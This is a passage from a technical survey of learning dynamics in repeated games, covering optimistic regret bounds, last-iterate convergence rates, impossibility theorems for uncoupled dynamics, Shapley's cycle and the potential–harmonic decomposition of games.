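Reg(T) ≤ α + β Σ |uₜ − uₜ₋₁|² − γ Σ |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|².

Here the size of a payoff change is the largest change in any one action's payoff, and the size of a move is the sum of the absolute changes in the actions' probabilities. For optimistic multiplicative weights with d actions, α = (ln d)/η, β = η and γ = 1/(4η).

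The α term accounts for regret from starting at the wrong strategy. The β term accounts for forecasting errors, since the player uses uₜ₋₁ as the forecast of uₜ. The γ term is subtracted because a player who moves towards payoffs that then arrive as forecast does better than any fixed strategy would, and the advantage grows with the distance moved. The standard bound for ordinary multiplicative weights includes the size of the whole payoff vector in each round, so it grows with T no matter how little the opponent's strategy changes.

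In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, Row's payoff vector changes only when Column moves, and by no more than Column moves. Column's credit for moving can therefore cover Row's forecasting errors, and the reverse. Adding the two bounds gives

0 ≤ Reg_Row + Reg_Column ≤ 2 ln d/η − (1/(4η) − η) × (total squared movement).

The zero on the left comes from the averaging identity. If η is below 1/2, the total squared movement of both players over all rounds can't exceed a fixed number. With two actions each and a step size of 1/4, that number is about 7.4. The example above still converged with a step size of 0.5, which is at the boundary of the range this argument covers. In a potential game, the limit on movement came from the limited range of the potential, while here it exists because two opponents can't both beat their best fixed action.

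Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) drew two consequences from the bounded total. First, each player's own regret never exceeds a constant, because the forecasting errors have a finite sum. Second, some early round must have little movement. Under a smooth regularizer, a player who hardly moves has little to gain by deviating, as in potential games, so players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within O(1/ε²) rounds. This is again a best-iterate bound. The same techniques show that the last iterate converges, but they give no rate. The O(1/ε²) bound excludes the entropy regularizer, so it doesn't cover optimistic multiplicative weights, although the movement bound does.

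Mertikopoulos and colleagues wrote that a regret-based analysis can't distinguish a system that stabilises from one that cycles. That is true of regret bounds of order √T, and even of constant ones, but a bound with the negative term can distinguish them because that term measures how much the players moved.

The argument needs only the regret bound and a sum of regrets that can't be negative. Anagnostides and colleagues list these games:

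- two-player zero-sum games;
- zero-sum polymatrix games, where each player sits at a node of a network, plays a two-player game with every neighbour using one strategy for all of them, and the payoffs of all players sum to zero;
- the same networks with a constant sum instead of zero;
- strategically zero-sum games, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial defined as two-player games that are strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, and networks of them.

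In a game of the last kind, Column might lose 2 whenever Row wins 1. Row's regret plus half of Column's then can't be negative, which serves the same purpose. Cai and colleagues (2025) extended the averaging identity to networks, where the sum of all players' possible gains from deviating at the average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T.

Players can use different optimistic rules and regularizers, and can forecast with an average of several past payoff vectors instead of the last one. With n players and payoffs between −1 and 1, the step size must be at most 1/(4(n − 1)). The result also extends to games played in stages with hidden cards. In tests on two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, the gap of the current strategies fell over 10,000 rounds, and it fell faster with larger steps.

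### Rates for the last iterate

A best-iterate bound becomes a last-iterate bound if play can't get much worse after a good round. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, proved that this condition holds for the optimistic gradient method. Some round has small gradients, and in every later round the gradients are at most a constant factor larger. After T rounds the gap is of order 1/√T, and no method in a broad class that includes this one has a better rate. Their theorem covers smooth monotone games, which include the game with payoff xy and other zero-sum games where each player's payoff is concave in their own action. The theorem requires unbounded actions, and they left constrained actions, such as probabilities, to later work.

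According to Cai and colleagues (2024), two groups proved in 2022 the 1/√T rate for the optimistic gradient method on probabilities, with constants that depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2021 result by Wei and others that the same method eventually converges much faster, with the distance to equilibrium shrinking by a constant factor per round (linear convergence). But that factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

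Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that optimistic multiplicative weights converges when the equilibrium is unique, but they gave no rate. Wei and others proved a linear rate under the same assumption.

| Rule | Rate for current strategies | Unique equilibrium needed? | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient, unbounded actions | 1/√T | no | smoothness of the payoffs, starting distance |
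| Optimistic gradient, probabilities | 1/√T | no | number of actions, size of payoffs |
| Optimistic gradient, probabilities | linear | no | depend on the game, can be arbitrarily bad |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | linear | yes | depend on the game, can be arbitrarily bad |

In every row, all players use the rule with a small constant step size and see what each of their actions would have earned against the others' current strategies.

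It is now fairly clear how bad the constants in the last row can get. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. With a small step size η, the KL divergence from equilibrium falls in every round by between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times the sum of the two players' payoff variances, each taken across that player's own actions. The same variance pushes ordinary multiplicative weights outwards. In matching pennies, the sum is 0.46 at p = q = 0.8, but 0.08 at 0.99 and 0.008 at 0.999. Play near the boundary therefore moves towards equilibrium very slowly, even when a player has a lot to gain by switching.

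When a game's equilibrium is near a corner, play stays there for a long time. The guaranteed convergence rate contains a factor that is exponentially small in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2026) constructed games in which play converges that slowly. The factor e^(−1/δ) is about 1 in 22,000 for δ = 0.1 and about 1 in 500 million for δ = 0.05.

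How close play gets to equilibrium also depends on the measure used. For two-action games with a mixed equilibrium, starting from equal probabilities, they proved that the smallest duality gap in T rounds is of order √(log T / T) for every δ. Yet for every T there is such a game in which play stays at least 1/3 away from equilibrium, in total variation distance, in each of the first T rounds. A program that can check the gap and stop when it is small will do well in such a game, but players who keep playing may not.

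### Rules that can't forget

Cai and colleagues (2024) used a game in which each player has two actions to show that this kind of slowness affects optimistic FTRL in general. The table shows what Row pays Column, where δ is a small positive number.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 1 |

For δ = 0.01, in the only equilibrium, Row plays action 1 with probability 0.990 and Column plays action 1 with probability 0.495. Both players start at 1/2, and play then goes through three stages.

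1. Row often plays action 2, so Column shifts towards action 2, which makes action 1 better for Row. Row's probability of action 1 soon passes 0.990.
2. Column now prefers action 1, but by at most 0.01 per round, since Row's action 1 pays Column almost the same either way. Column takes on the order of 1/δ rounds to climb back to 0.495. During that time action 1 keeps looking better to Row, whose score lead for it grows to order 1/δ.
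3. When Column passes 0.495, Row should start moving back to action 2. But Row must first work off the accumulated lead, which takes order 1/δ rounds again. Column meanwhile overshoots well past 1/2, and Row could gain a constant amount by switching.

After order 1/δ rounds the gap is still a constant, and δ can be arbitrarily small, so no bound on the last iterate can depend only on T and the number of actions. The optimistic gradient method follows the first two stages but not the third. Once Row's probability of action 1 reaches 1, the method discards any further push toward that action, so Row responds soon after Column crosses the line.

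The result holds for entropy, squared length and two other common regularizers at any sufficiently small constant step size, and it extends to games with more actions. Cai and colleagues (2024) needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate the game with δ = 0.01, because Row's probability of action 2 could fall below e^(−50). They conjecture that shrinking the step size over time wouldn't help, since slower players take longer to undo a lead.

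This is the same long memory that makes FTRL exponentially slow on the staircases of potential games. The delay there needed many actions, but here two are enough, because one player's incentive to correct course can be made tiny while the other's lead keeps growing. Optimistic multiplicative weights still converges in all these games, since each has a unique equilibrium, but no bound on how long it takes can be independent of the game.

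### Playing the average

Because average strategies converge reliably, players could play the averages themselves. Cai and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method in which each player privately runs a learning rule and, in round t, plays the average of the strategies the rule has produced so far.

The difficulty is that the rule needs the payoffs against the others' proposed strategies, which nobody played. In a two-player game these can be worked out, because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. The payoff vector ūₜ that a player observes against the opponent's average is the average of the vectors against each proposal, so

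uₜ = t ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁).

If an action earned 0.2 in round 1 and 0.5 in round 2 against the average of the opponent's first two proposals, it would have earned 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 against the second proposal alone. The player feeds 0.8 to the rule, which is what the rule would have received in ordinary play. The rule therefore makes the same proposals, and the strategies the players use are the averages of those proposals.

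Applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, the method gives current strategies with a gap of order (log d)/T in zero-sum polymatrix games with d actions per player. Earlier methods with a 1/T rate had constants polynomial in d. The new guarantee holds in every round, whereas some earlier results fix T in advance and cover only round T. According to the paper, anyone can achieve that weaker guarantee by playing any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and then playing the average once.

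The lesson about forgetting also needs qualifying, because the new rule has a very long memory and its last iterate still converges quickly in every game. Its memory is long since round t's proposal gets a weight of only 1/t. Long memory hurts when old payoffs commit a player to an outdated action, but here old payoffs only steady the average.

The method's drawback is the feedback it requires. Players exchange no messages and needn't know each other's payoffs, but all of them must use the method from the same round on, or the recovered payoffs are wrong. A player who suspects that others aren't doing so can track their own regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if it grows too large. The recovery also multiplies errors by t, so in round 1,000 an error of 0.001 in an observed payoff becomes an error of 1.

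If players see only their own realised payoffs, they must therefore estimate each action's payoff very precisely. The version for this case keeps each strategy, plus a little exploration, for a block of rounds proportional to t⁴. In block t a player explores only about 1/t of the time, so a rarely played action may get only about t³ samples. The error in its estimated payoff can then be of order t^(−3/2), and the error in the recovered payoff of order t^(−1/2). The credit for movement in the regret bound offsets part of this, so only the squares of the errors count, and their sum grows like the logarithm of the number of blocks. After t blocks the gap is therefore about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. Since t blocks take on the order of t⁵ rounds, the rate is roughly T^(−1/5). Ten blocks take about 25,000 rounds, before constant factors. The players must also start each new block at the same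 time. Cai and colleagues (2025) note a further limit, that payoffs must be linear in the other players' joint strategy. This holds for networks of two-player games but not for general three-player games.

### Regret matching that sets its own step size

The average strategies of regret matching converge in every finite zero-sum game, but its current strategies may not. Even with regret matching plus, the current strategies fail to converge in a particular game with three actions per player. Earlier fixes restarted the algorithm, smoothed it or altered the payoffs.

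Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, analysed a variant that needs none of these. It starts from the scores of regret matching plus. In each round, the player adds a forecast of the payoffs to the scores, then subtracts the same number from each score and sets negative results to zero. The number is chosen to keep the length of the score vector unchanged. The adjusted scores give a lookahead strategy. The player observes the payoffs at that strategy, uses them to compute the actual strategy for the round, and then updates the scores. Multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change the players' strategies.

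The length of the score vector acts as the inverse of the step size, as it did in potential games. The squared lengths grow by at most a constant times the total squared distance between lookahead and real strategies, and that total is at most a constant times the lengths. The squared lengths are therefore at most a constant times the lengths, plus another constant, so the lengths are bounded. Since they also never shrink, they converge, and so does the step size.

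Li and Huang proved that the current strategies then converge to a single equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, even one with many equilibria. The linear rate applies once play is near a unique equilibrium, and only if the limiting step size times the largest singular value of a payoff matrix is below 1. That matrix covers the actions the equilibrium uses, with the value of the game subtracted from each entry. Li and Huang could determine the limit numerically in 184 of 216 random games, and all 184 met the condition. The median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000.

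The rate still has to depend on the game because the scores accumulate all past payoffs and are never reset. The method also assumes that both players run it and that each sees the payoffs of all actions twice per round. A program playing against itself can easily meet these assumptions, but independent players would need an extra round for every lookahead.

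## General games and games close to a potential game

Every convergence proof so far has relied on a link between the players' payoffs, such as a shared potential or payoffs that sum to zero. Most games have no such link, so simple learning rules can cycle forever, and no rule of this kind works in every game.

### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game in which even the averages of fictitious play never converge. In the version below, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The winner gets 1, and a tie gives both players 0.

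| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays C | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3. In any cell without a tie, the loser gains 1 by switching to the action that beats the winner's. If the loser keeps switching this way, play cycles through (A, B), (A, C), (B, C), (B, A), (C, A) and (C, B).

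Suppose fictitious play starts at (A, B) and players keep their current action in a tie. The first eight stages last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds, and later stages are each about 1.47 times as long as the one before. When a player switches to a new action, the old one makes up about 59% of that player's history, and the other two make up 28% and 13%. The frequencies therefore keep oscillating and do not converge to 1/3.

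One player or the other wins each round, so together they earn 1 per round, more than the 2/3 they would earn at the equilibrium.

We write d for each player's payoff from a tie. Shapley's game has d = 0, and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie is worth half a win, has d = 1/2. Equal mixing is an equilibrium for every d and gives each player an expected payoff of (1 + d)/3.

### Why no uncoupled rule works everywhere

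Shapley's players follow one particular rule, so a better one might succeed. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, ruled this out for a broad class of rules, whether or not the players behave sensibly. Their theorem has five premises:

- The rule is uncoupled, so a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the others' payoff functions.
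- The rule is deterministic and runs in continuous time.
- It depends only on the current strategies, not on earlier play.
- It varies smoothly with the strategies, and the equilibrium must be stable in a strong sense: small displacements die out exponentially.
- It must converge in every game close to a given one, including the game itself.

The proof uses a game introduced by James Jordan. Three players stand in a ring, and each chooses A or B and earns 1 if that choice differs from the next player's. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose A with probability 1/2.

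If player 3's payoff for choosing A when player 1 chooses B rises from 1 to about 1.083, player 3 is indifferent only if player 1 chooses A with probability 0.52. The equilibrium therefore moves to (0.52, 1/2, 1/2), and the rule must keep player 1 still there. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 still at (0.52, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game.

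The same argument works for any probability near 1/2, so player 1's rate of change doesn't respond to player 1's own displacement. The same is true of the other two players. The matrix that describes small displacements therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability requires all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible. Mixed equilibria of potential games are saddle points for a similar reason.

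If players know one another's payoffs, they can avoid the problem by computing the equilibrium and moving straight towards it. The theorem also doesn't apply to potential games and zero-sum games, because in those games a player's own payoffs carry information about the others'. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in every game, which led Hart and Mas-Colell to suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which some coordination has to come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.

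### Random search and memory

Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell allowed random moves in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), where players see everyone's realised actions. Random moves do not guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium if players remember only the last round. A player who is best-responding must then keep the same action, because in some other game with the same payoffs for that player, the current profile is the only equilibrium. In some games, play can therefore get stuck away from the pure equilibrium.

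Players who remember only the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. Each player repeats their action if no player changed actions between those rounds and their own action is a best response. Otherwise, they choose at random. Players settle only after they reach an equilibrium by chance and then repeat it by chance. With two players, ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, this takes roughly 10,000 rounds. With 20 players and two actions each, it takes about a trillion.

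To reach mixed equilibria, players choose actions at random until they happen to play the same block of K rounds twice in a row and each player's frequencies in that block are nearly a best response to the others'. From then on, they draw their actions independently from those frequencies. The current strategies converge to an approximate equilibrium in every game, but the search can take extremely long. Hart and Mas-Colell show that blocks of 40 rounds are sufficient for a 0.2-Nash equilibrium when two players have two actions each and payoffs are at most 1. The probability that 40 random rounds repeat the previous 40 is about 1 in 10²⁴.

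Players also need to store the block permanently. If they look only at a fixed number of recent rounds, their strategies fail to converge in some games. Any sequence of play with positive probability, such as the same action profile in all of those rounds, eventually recurs, and a player who sees only that sequence cannot tell which of two games the others are playing.

This is more like exhaustive search than learning. Hart and Mas-Colell note that the guarantee would fail even if players were only barred from choosing their currently worst action. In Jordan's game each player has two actions, so this rule would force them to play best responses, and play would never settle.

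### Rules with extra variables

A deterministic rule can also get around the theorem by carrying extra variables, such as a forecast of payoffs. Optimistic rules, which work in rounds, do something similar by storing the previous payoff vector. The extra variables add rows to the matrix that describes small displacements, and the diagonal entries in those rows can be negative, so the eigenvalue argument no longer applies.

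Toonsi and Shamma (2025) proved in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that whenever a finite game has a fully mixed equilibrium that satisfies a regularity condition, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. Almost all games satisfy the condition.

However, the learning rule has to suit the game. Toonsi and Shamma constructed pairs of games in which any rule that is locally stable at one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable at the other's. The games in each pair differ in which players interact, so whether a rule converges can depend on a network of interactions that no individual player sees.

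*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) shows that learning rules that converge to the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game must have unstable internal variables. These variables can grow without limit even when payoffs are constant, which is when a sensible learner should settle on the best action. The mixed equilibrium also has lower payoffs than either pure equilibrium.

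### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, showed that no rule converges to equilibrium in every game under a demanding definition of convergence, even if players know everything about the game. The definition requires the equilibria to be resting points. It also requires a measure of progress that falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

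The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a single closed loop. The set of all strategy profiles is a solid block without holes. If all play moved steadily down towards the loop, the block would shrink continuously onto a thin tube around it. This is impossible because the tube forms a ring with a hole in the middle, and continuous shrinking of this kind cannot create a hole.

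A loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences in the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive volume, but only if the approximate equilibria are also resting points. The theorem doesn't cover random rules. In almost every game, a rule that moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium meets their definition.

To follow that rule, players must first find an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard even with two players. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that no rule whose steps each take polynomial time to compute converges in every game unless P = PPAD, which researchers think unlikely. The PPAD-hardness of finding equilibria doesn't prove this, because such a rule could take exponentially many steps to converge.

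They proved special cases of the conjecture. For the straight-line rule, the direction of a single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and they showed how to find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time, so an easy way to compute the step would also make it easy to find an equilibrium. If a rule had an easily computed measure of progress, finding equilibria in general games would be no harder than the problems in a class that includes finding mixed equilibria of congestion games. The full conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues argue that the usual methods for proving such results, which treat the rule as a black box, are unlikely to settle it.

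### Only strict equilibria attract

No rule of these kinds reaches equilibrium in every game, but researchers know exactly which equilibria the standard rules can reach. An equilibrium attracts play if players who start nearby stay nearby and converge to it. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues showed that mixed equilibria do not attract play under FTRL. Giannou and others proved in 2021 that an equilibrium attracts play under FTRL if and only if it is strict, a result cited in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025).

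A fully mixed equilibrium cannot be attracting under continuous-time FTRL, because FTRL preserves volume in the space of score differences. An attracting point would shrink a whole region of starting points toward itself. The same conservation of volume made zero-sum play recurrent.

The result is about attraction, so it allows convergence from exceptional starts, as when the two drivers begin with equal probabilities. It also allows different starts to lead to different mixed equilibria, as with the three drivers on two roads. Optimistic rules converge to mixed equilibria in zero-sum games, but the result does not apply to them because they are not plain FTRL.

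### Which mixed equilibria players can learn

Some mixed equilibria neither attract nor repel. In matching pennies, continuous-time play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, so a small inward pull would make it converge. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies when such a pull leads to convergence. In its model, players repeatedly move part of the way towards a smoothed best response, which puts some probability on every action. The smoothing provides the inward pull, as friction does in bilinear games.

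Whether an equilibrium is "uniformly stable" depends on the second derivatives of the payoffs. If a mixed equilibrium and the strategies around it are uniformly stable, players with a small enough step size converge to a point near it, and less smoothing brings that point closer. With T rounds, the distance to equilibrium can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2), which is slower than convergence to strict equilibria. If the equilibrium itself is not uniformly stable, some of these learning rules cannot get closer to it than a certain distance, whatever the step size.

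This fits the result about strict equilibria because the exact mixed equilibrium still doesn't attract play under FTRL. The smoothing creates a nearby resting point that attracts play instead.

Uniform stability also has an economic meaning. In two-player games, under mild conditions, it is equivalent to there being no joint change of strategies that makes everyone better off. (The comparison ignores any part of a player's payoff that depends only on the others' actions.) Rock-paper-scissors passes this test because one player's gain is the other's loss. Changing the value of a tie breaks it:

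- If d is above 1/2, both players do better by always choosing the same action, which pays d instead of (1 + d)/3.
- If d is below 1/2, both do better if Row always chooses A and Column mixes equally between B and C, which pays each of them 1/2.

The mixed equilibrium of Shapley's game therefore fails the test, and the players are better off not reaching it. A strict equilibrium can also be bad for the players, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is strict but both players would do better if they both cooperated.

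### Close to equilibrium or better off

Optimistic rules offer a related guarantee in general games, which Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2022. It uses the version of Roughgarden's smoothness condition for payoffs. Let OPT be the highest possible total payoff, and suppose that players who each switched alone to their part of the best outcome would together earn at least λ·OPT minus μ times the current total. Regret measures how much players lose by not switching, so the average total payoff W over T rounds satisfies

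(1 + μ)W ≥ λ·OPT − (sum of all players' regrets)/T.

If regret per round tends to zero, W is eventually at least about λ·OPT/(1 + μ), the standard welfare guarantee. But regrets can be negative. Under optimistic mirror descent with a smooth regularizer, players who stay away from equilibrium have to keep moving, and the negative term in their regret bound grows with every move. For any γ > 0 and enough rounds, of order 1/γ², one of two things happens. Either some round was an O(γ)-Nash equilibrium, or

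W ≥ [λ·OPT + γ²/(16η)] / (1 + μ).

In a zero-sum game the sum of regrets cannot be negative, so the players must eventually come near equilibrium. In other games, players who never come near equilibrium earn more than the standard guarantee, but only slightly. With γ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the bonus is at most about 0.006 per round. The guarantee can also be well below what the players would earn at a good equilibrium.

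### Distance to a potential game

Real payoffs rarely have an exact potential, so the results on potential games would be of little use if they failed after a tiny change. Candogan and colleagues compare what each player gains by changing strategy alone in two games, and define the distance δ between the games as the largest difference in these gains. Convex optimisation then finds the closest potential game.

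| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Row plays B | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |

The players who move gain 6, 4, −8 and 6 around the loop from (A, A) through (A, B), (B, B) and (B, A) back to (A, A). These gains sum to 8. In a potential game they would sum to zero, so the four gains must change by a total of 8, and at least one must change by 2 or more. Changing each by exactly 2 gives 4, 2, −10 and 4, which sum to zero, so the distance is 2. The original game and this potential game both have (B, B) as their only equilibrium. In both, improving moves lead to (B, B) and the frequencies of fictitious play converge to it.

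For a game at distance δ from a potential game, with h pure profiles in total, the known guarantees are as follows.

| Rule | What still holds |
|---|---|
| Improving moves, one player at a time | Play ends up among the δh-Nash equilibria |
| Log-linear learning | As β grows, play concentrates on 4δh-Nash equilibria |
| Fictitious play | Frequencies end up near an equilibrium if δ is small enough and the game has finitely many equilibria |
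| Mirror descent, smooth regularizer | The nearby potential rises unless play is at an O(√δ)-Nash equilibrium |

The first bound follows from counting the moves in a cycle. If a move gains its player g, the nearby game's potential rises by at least g − δ, so an improving move can lower the potential by at most δ. Suppose players repeat a cycle of improving moves that visits each profile at most once, and so has at most h moves. The potential must return to its starting value. If one move gained more than hδ, it would raise the potential by more than (h − 1)δ, and the other moves, at most h − 1 of them, could not undo the rise. Players can therefore cycle forever only through moves that each gain at most hδ.

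These bounds are weak in large games because they grow with the number of profiles, h. In the example, h is 4 and the bound allows gains of up to 8, although play settles at an equilibrium. With 100 drivers and ten roads, h is 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound is uninformative unless δ is almost zero.

Log-linear learning also has a more detailed bound. Each profile's long-run share of time differs from its share under the nearby potential by at most (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), where z = βδ(h − 1). In a game with two players and two actions each, with β = 3 and δ = 0.01, each share differs by at most 9 percentage points. A larger β favours the best profile more strongly but also increases the possible error.

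Anagnostides and colleagues' bound for mirror descent doesn't contain h, although its constants depend on the game. The ascent inequality guarantees that the potential rises by an amount proportional to the square of how far players move. If the payoffs differ from those of a potential game by δ, the rise may be smaller by an amount of order δ, so the potential is certain to rise only when players move by more than order √δ. Players who move less than that can gain at most order √δ by deviating. The potential therefore keeps rising until play reaches such a profile, but play isn't guaranteed to stay there.

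### A small change far from any potential game

Candogan and colleagues also show that small changes can have large effects in other games. Their example compares two versions of what amounts to rock-paper-scissors with high payoffs for ties, one with d = 1 and the other with d slightly lower, say 0.99. Both players start fictitious play at (A, A) and break ties between best responses alphabetically.

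With d = 1, A and C have the same payoff against A, so the players stay at (A, A) forever. With d = 0.99, C's payoff against A is 0.01 higher, and both players switch to C. They play C for 100 rounds, then B for about 9,900, then A for about 980,000, and keep cycling. The frequencies never converge to 1/3.

Actual play is much closer to equilibrium than the average frequencies in this game. The players always tie, and no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, so every round is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. But when the frequencies are split about evenly between B and C, a player could gain about 0.25 against them.

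The two games differ by only 0.01, but neither is near a potential game. Every move around the loop of six cells without ties gains 1. In a potential game those gains would sum to zero, so they must change by an average of 1, and the distance to any potential game is at least 1. The game in which all payoffs are zero is a potential game, and its distance is exactly 1 because no solo move in either of the two games gains or loses more than 1.

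### Splitting a game in two

Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, with coauthors, had earlier shown how to split any finite game into a potential part and a harmonic part, leaving aside payoffs that players cannot change by their own moves. The gain from each solo move is the sum of its gains in the two parts. The gains in the potential part come from a potential. In the harmonic part, the gains from all solo moves away from any pure profile sum to zero. In the two-action example above, the gains of 6, 4, −8 and 6 split into 4, 2, −10 and 4 in the potential part and 2 on every move in the harmonic part.

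Shapley's game also splits into a harmonic part, which is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and a potential part, which is a common-interest game where a tie lowers both players' payoffs by 1/2. The harmonic part drives players round the cycle, and the potential part keeps them on the six cells without ties.

Purely harmonic games have no strict equilibria, since every solo move away from a strict equilibrium loses and the gains could not sum to zero. Standard FTRL rules therefore have no equilibrium that attracts them. Under the replicator dynamics, something more specific happens. The logarithm of each action's probability grows at the rate at which that action beats the player's average payoff. Summing over all actions of all players gives the expected total gain from solo moves, which is zero at every profile in a harmonic game. So

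the product of all the players' probabilities never changes.

In matching pennies, this is the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) that kept play on closed loops. Since no probability can shrink to zero, play is recurrent, as in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues report that Legacci and others proved this recurrence for every harmonic game.

### Potentialness

Bichler and colleagues turned the split into a number. Let U be the length of the potential part, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared gains, and H the length of the harmonic part. The potentialness of the game is

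U / (U + H),

which is 1 for potential games and 0 for harmonic games. In the two-action example, U is about 11.7 and H is 4, so potentialness is 0.74. Their values for some standard games are below.

| Game | Potentialness | Does multiplicative weights reach a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.00 | no |
| Jordan's two-player version of matching pennies, varying payoffs | 0.00 to 0.50 | no |
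| Shapley's game | 0.36 | no |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.94 | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | yes |

They then drew a million random games for each combination of numbers of players and actions, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They sorted the games into 20 bands by potentialness and ran multiplicative weights for up to 2,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities. The step size started at 8 and fell to about 5.5, far larger than the ascent inequality would allow. They counted play as converged only if every player's payoff was within a relative error of 10⁻⁸ of the payoff from a best response.

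Play rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6, partly because strict equilibria are more common when potentialness is high. But even among games with a strict equilibrium, play reached equilibrium more often when potentialness was higher. Random starting points and smaller steps gave similar results. Larger games had lower potentialness on average, with less variation, so large random games are seldom close to potential games.

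Auctions and contests have more structure than random games. When bidders knew each other's values, all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, had very low potentialness and no pure equilibrium, and learning did not converge. Learning did converge in first-price and second-price auctions and in Tullock contests, where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid. These games had much higher potentialness. When Bichler and colleagues varied the weights on the two parts of each game, learning began to converge when a strict equilibrium appeared. The potentialness at which this happened differed from game to game, so no single value separates the games where learning converges from those where it doesn't.

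Potentialness can be very misleading. Rock-paper-scissors with heavily penalized ties (d = −10) has a potentialness of about 0.92 but no pure equilibrium. Its harmonic part is exactly as large as in Shapley's game, and only the penalty for ties is larger. When players improve one at a time, they avoid the ties and cycle through the other six cells forever, with the player who moves gaining 1 each time.
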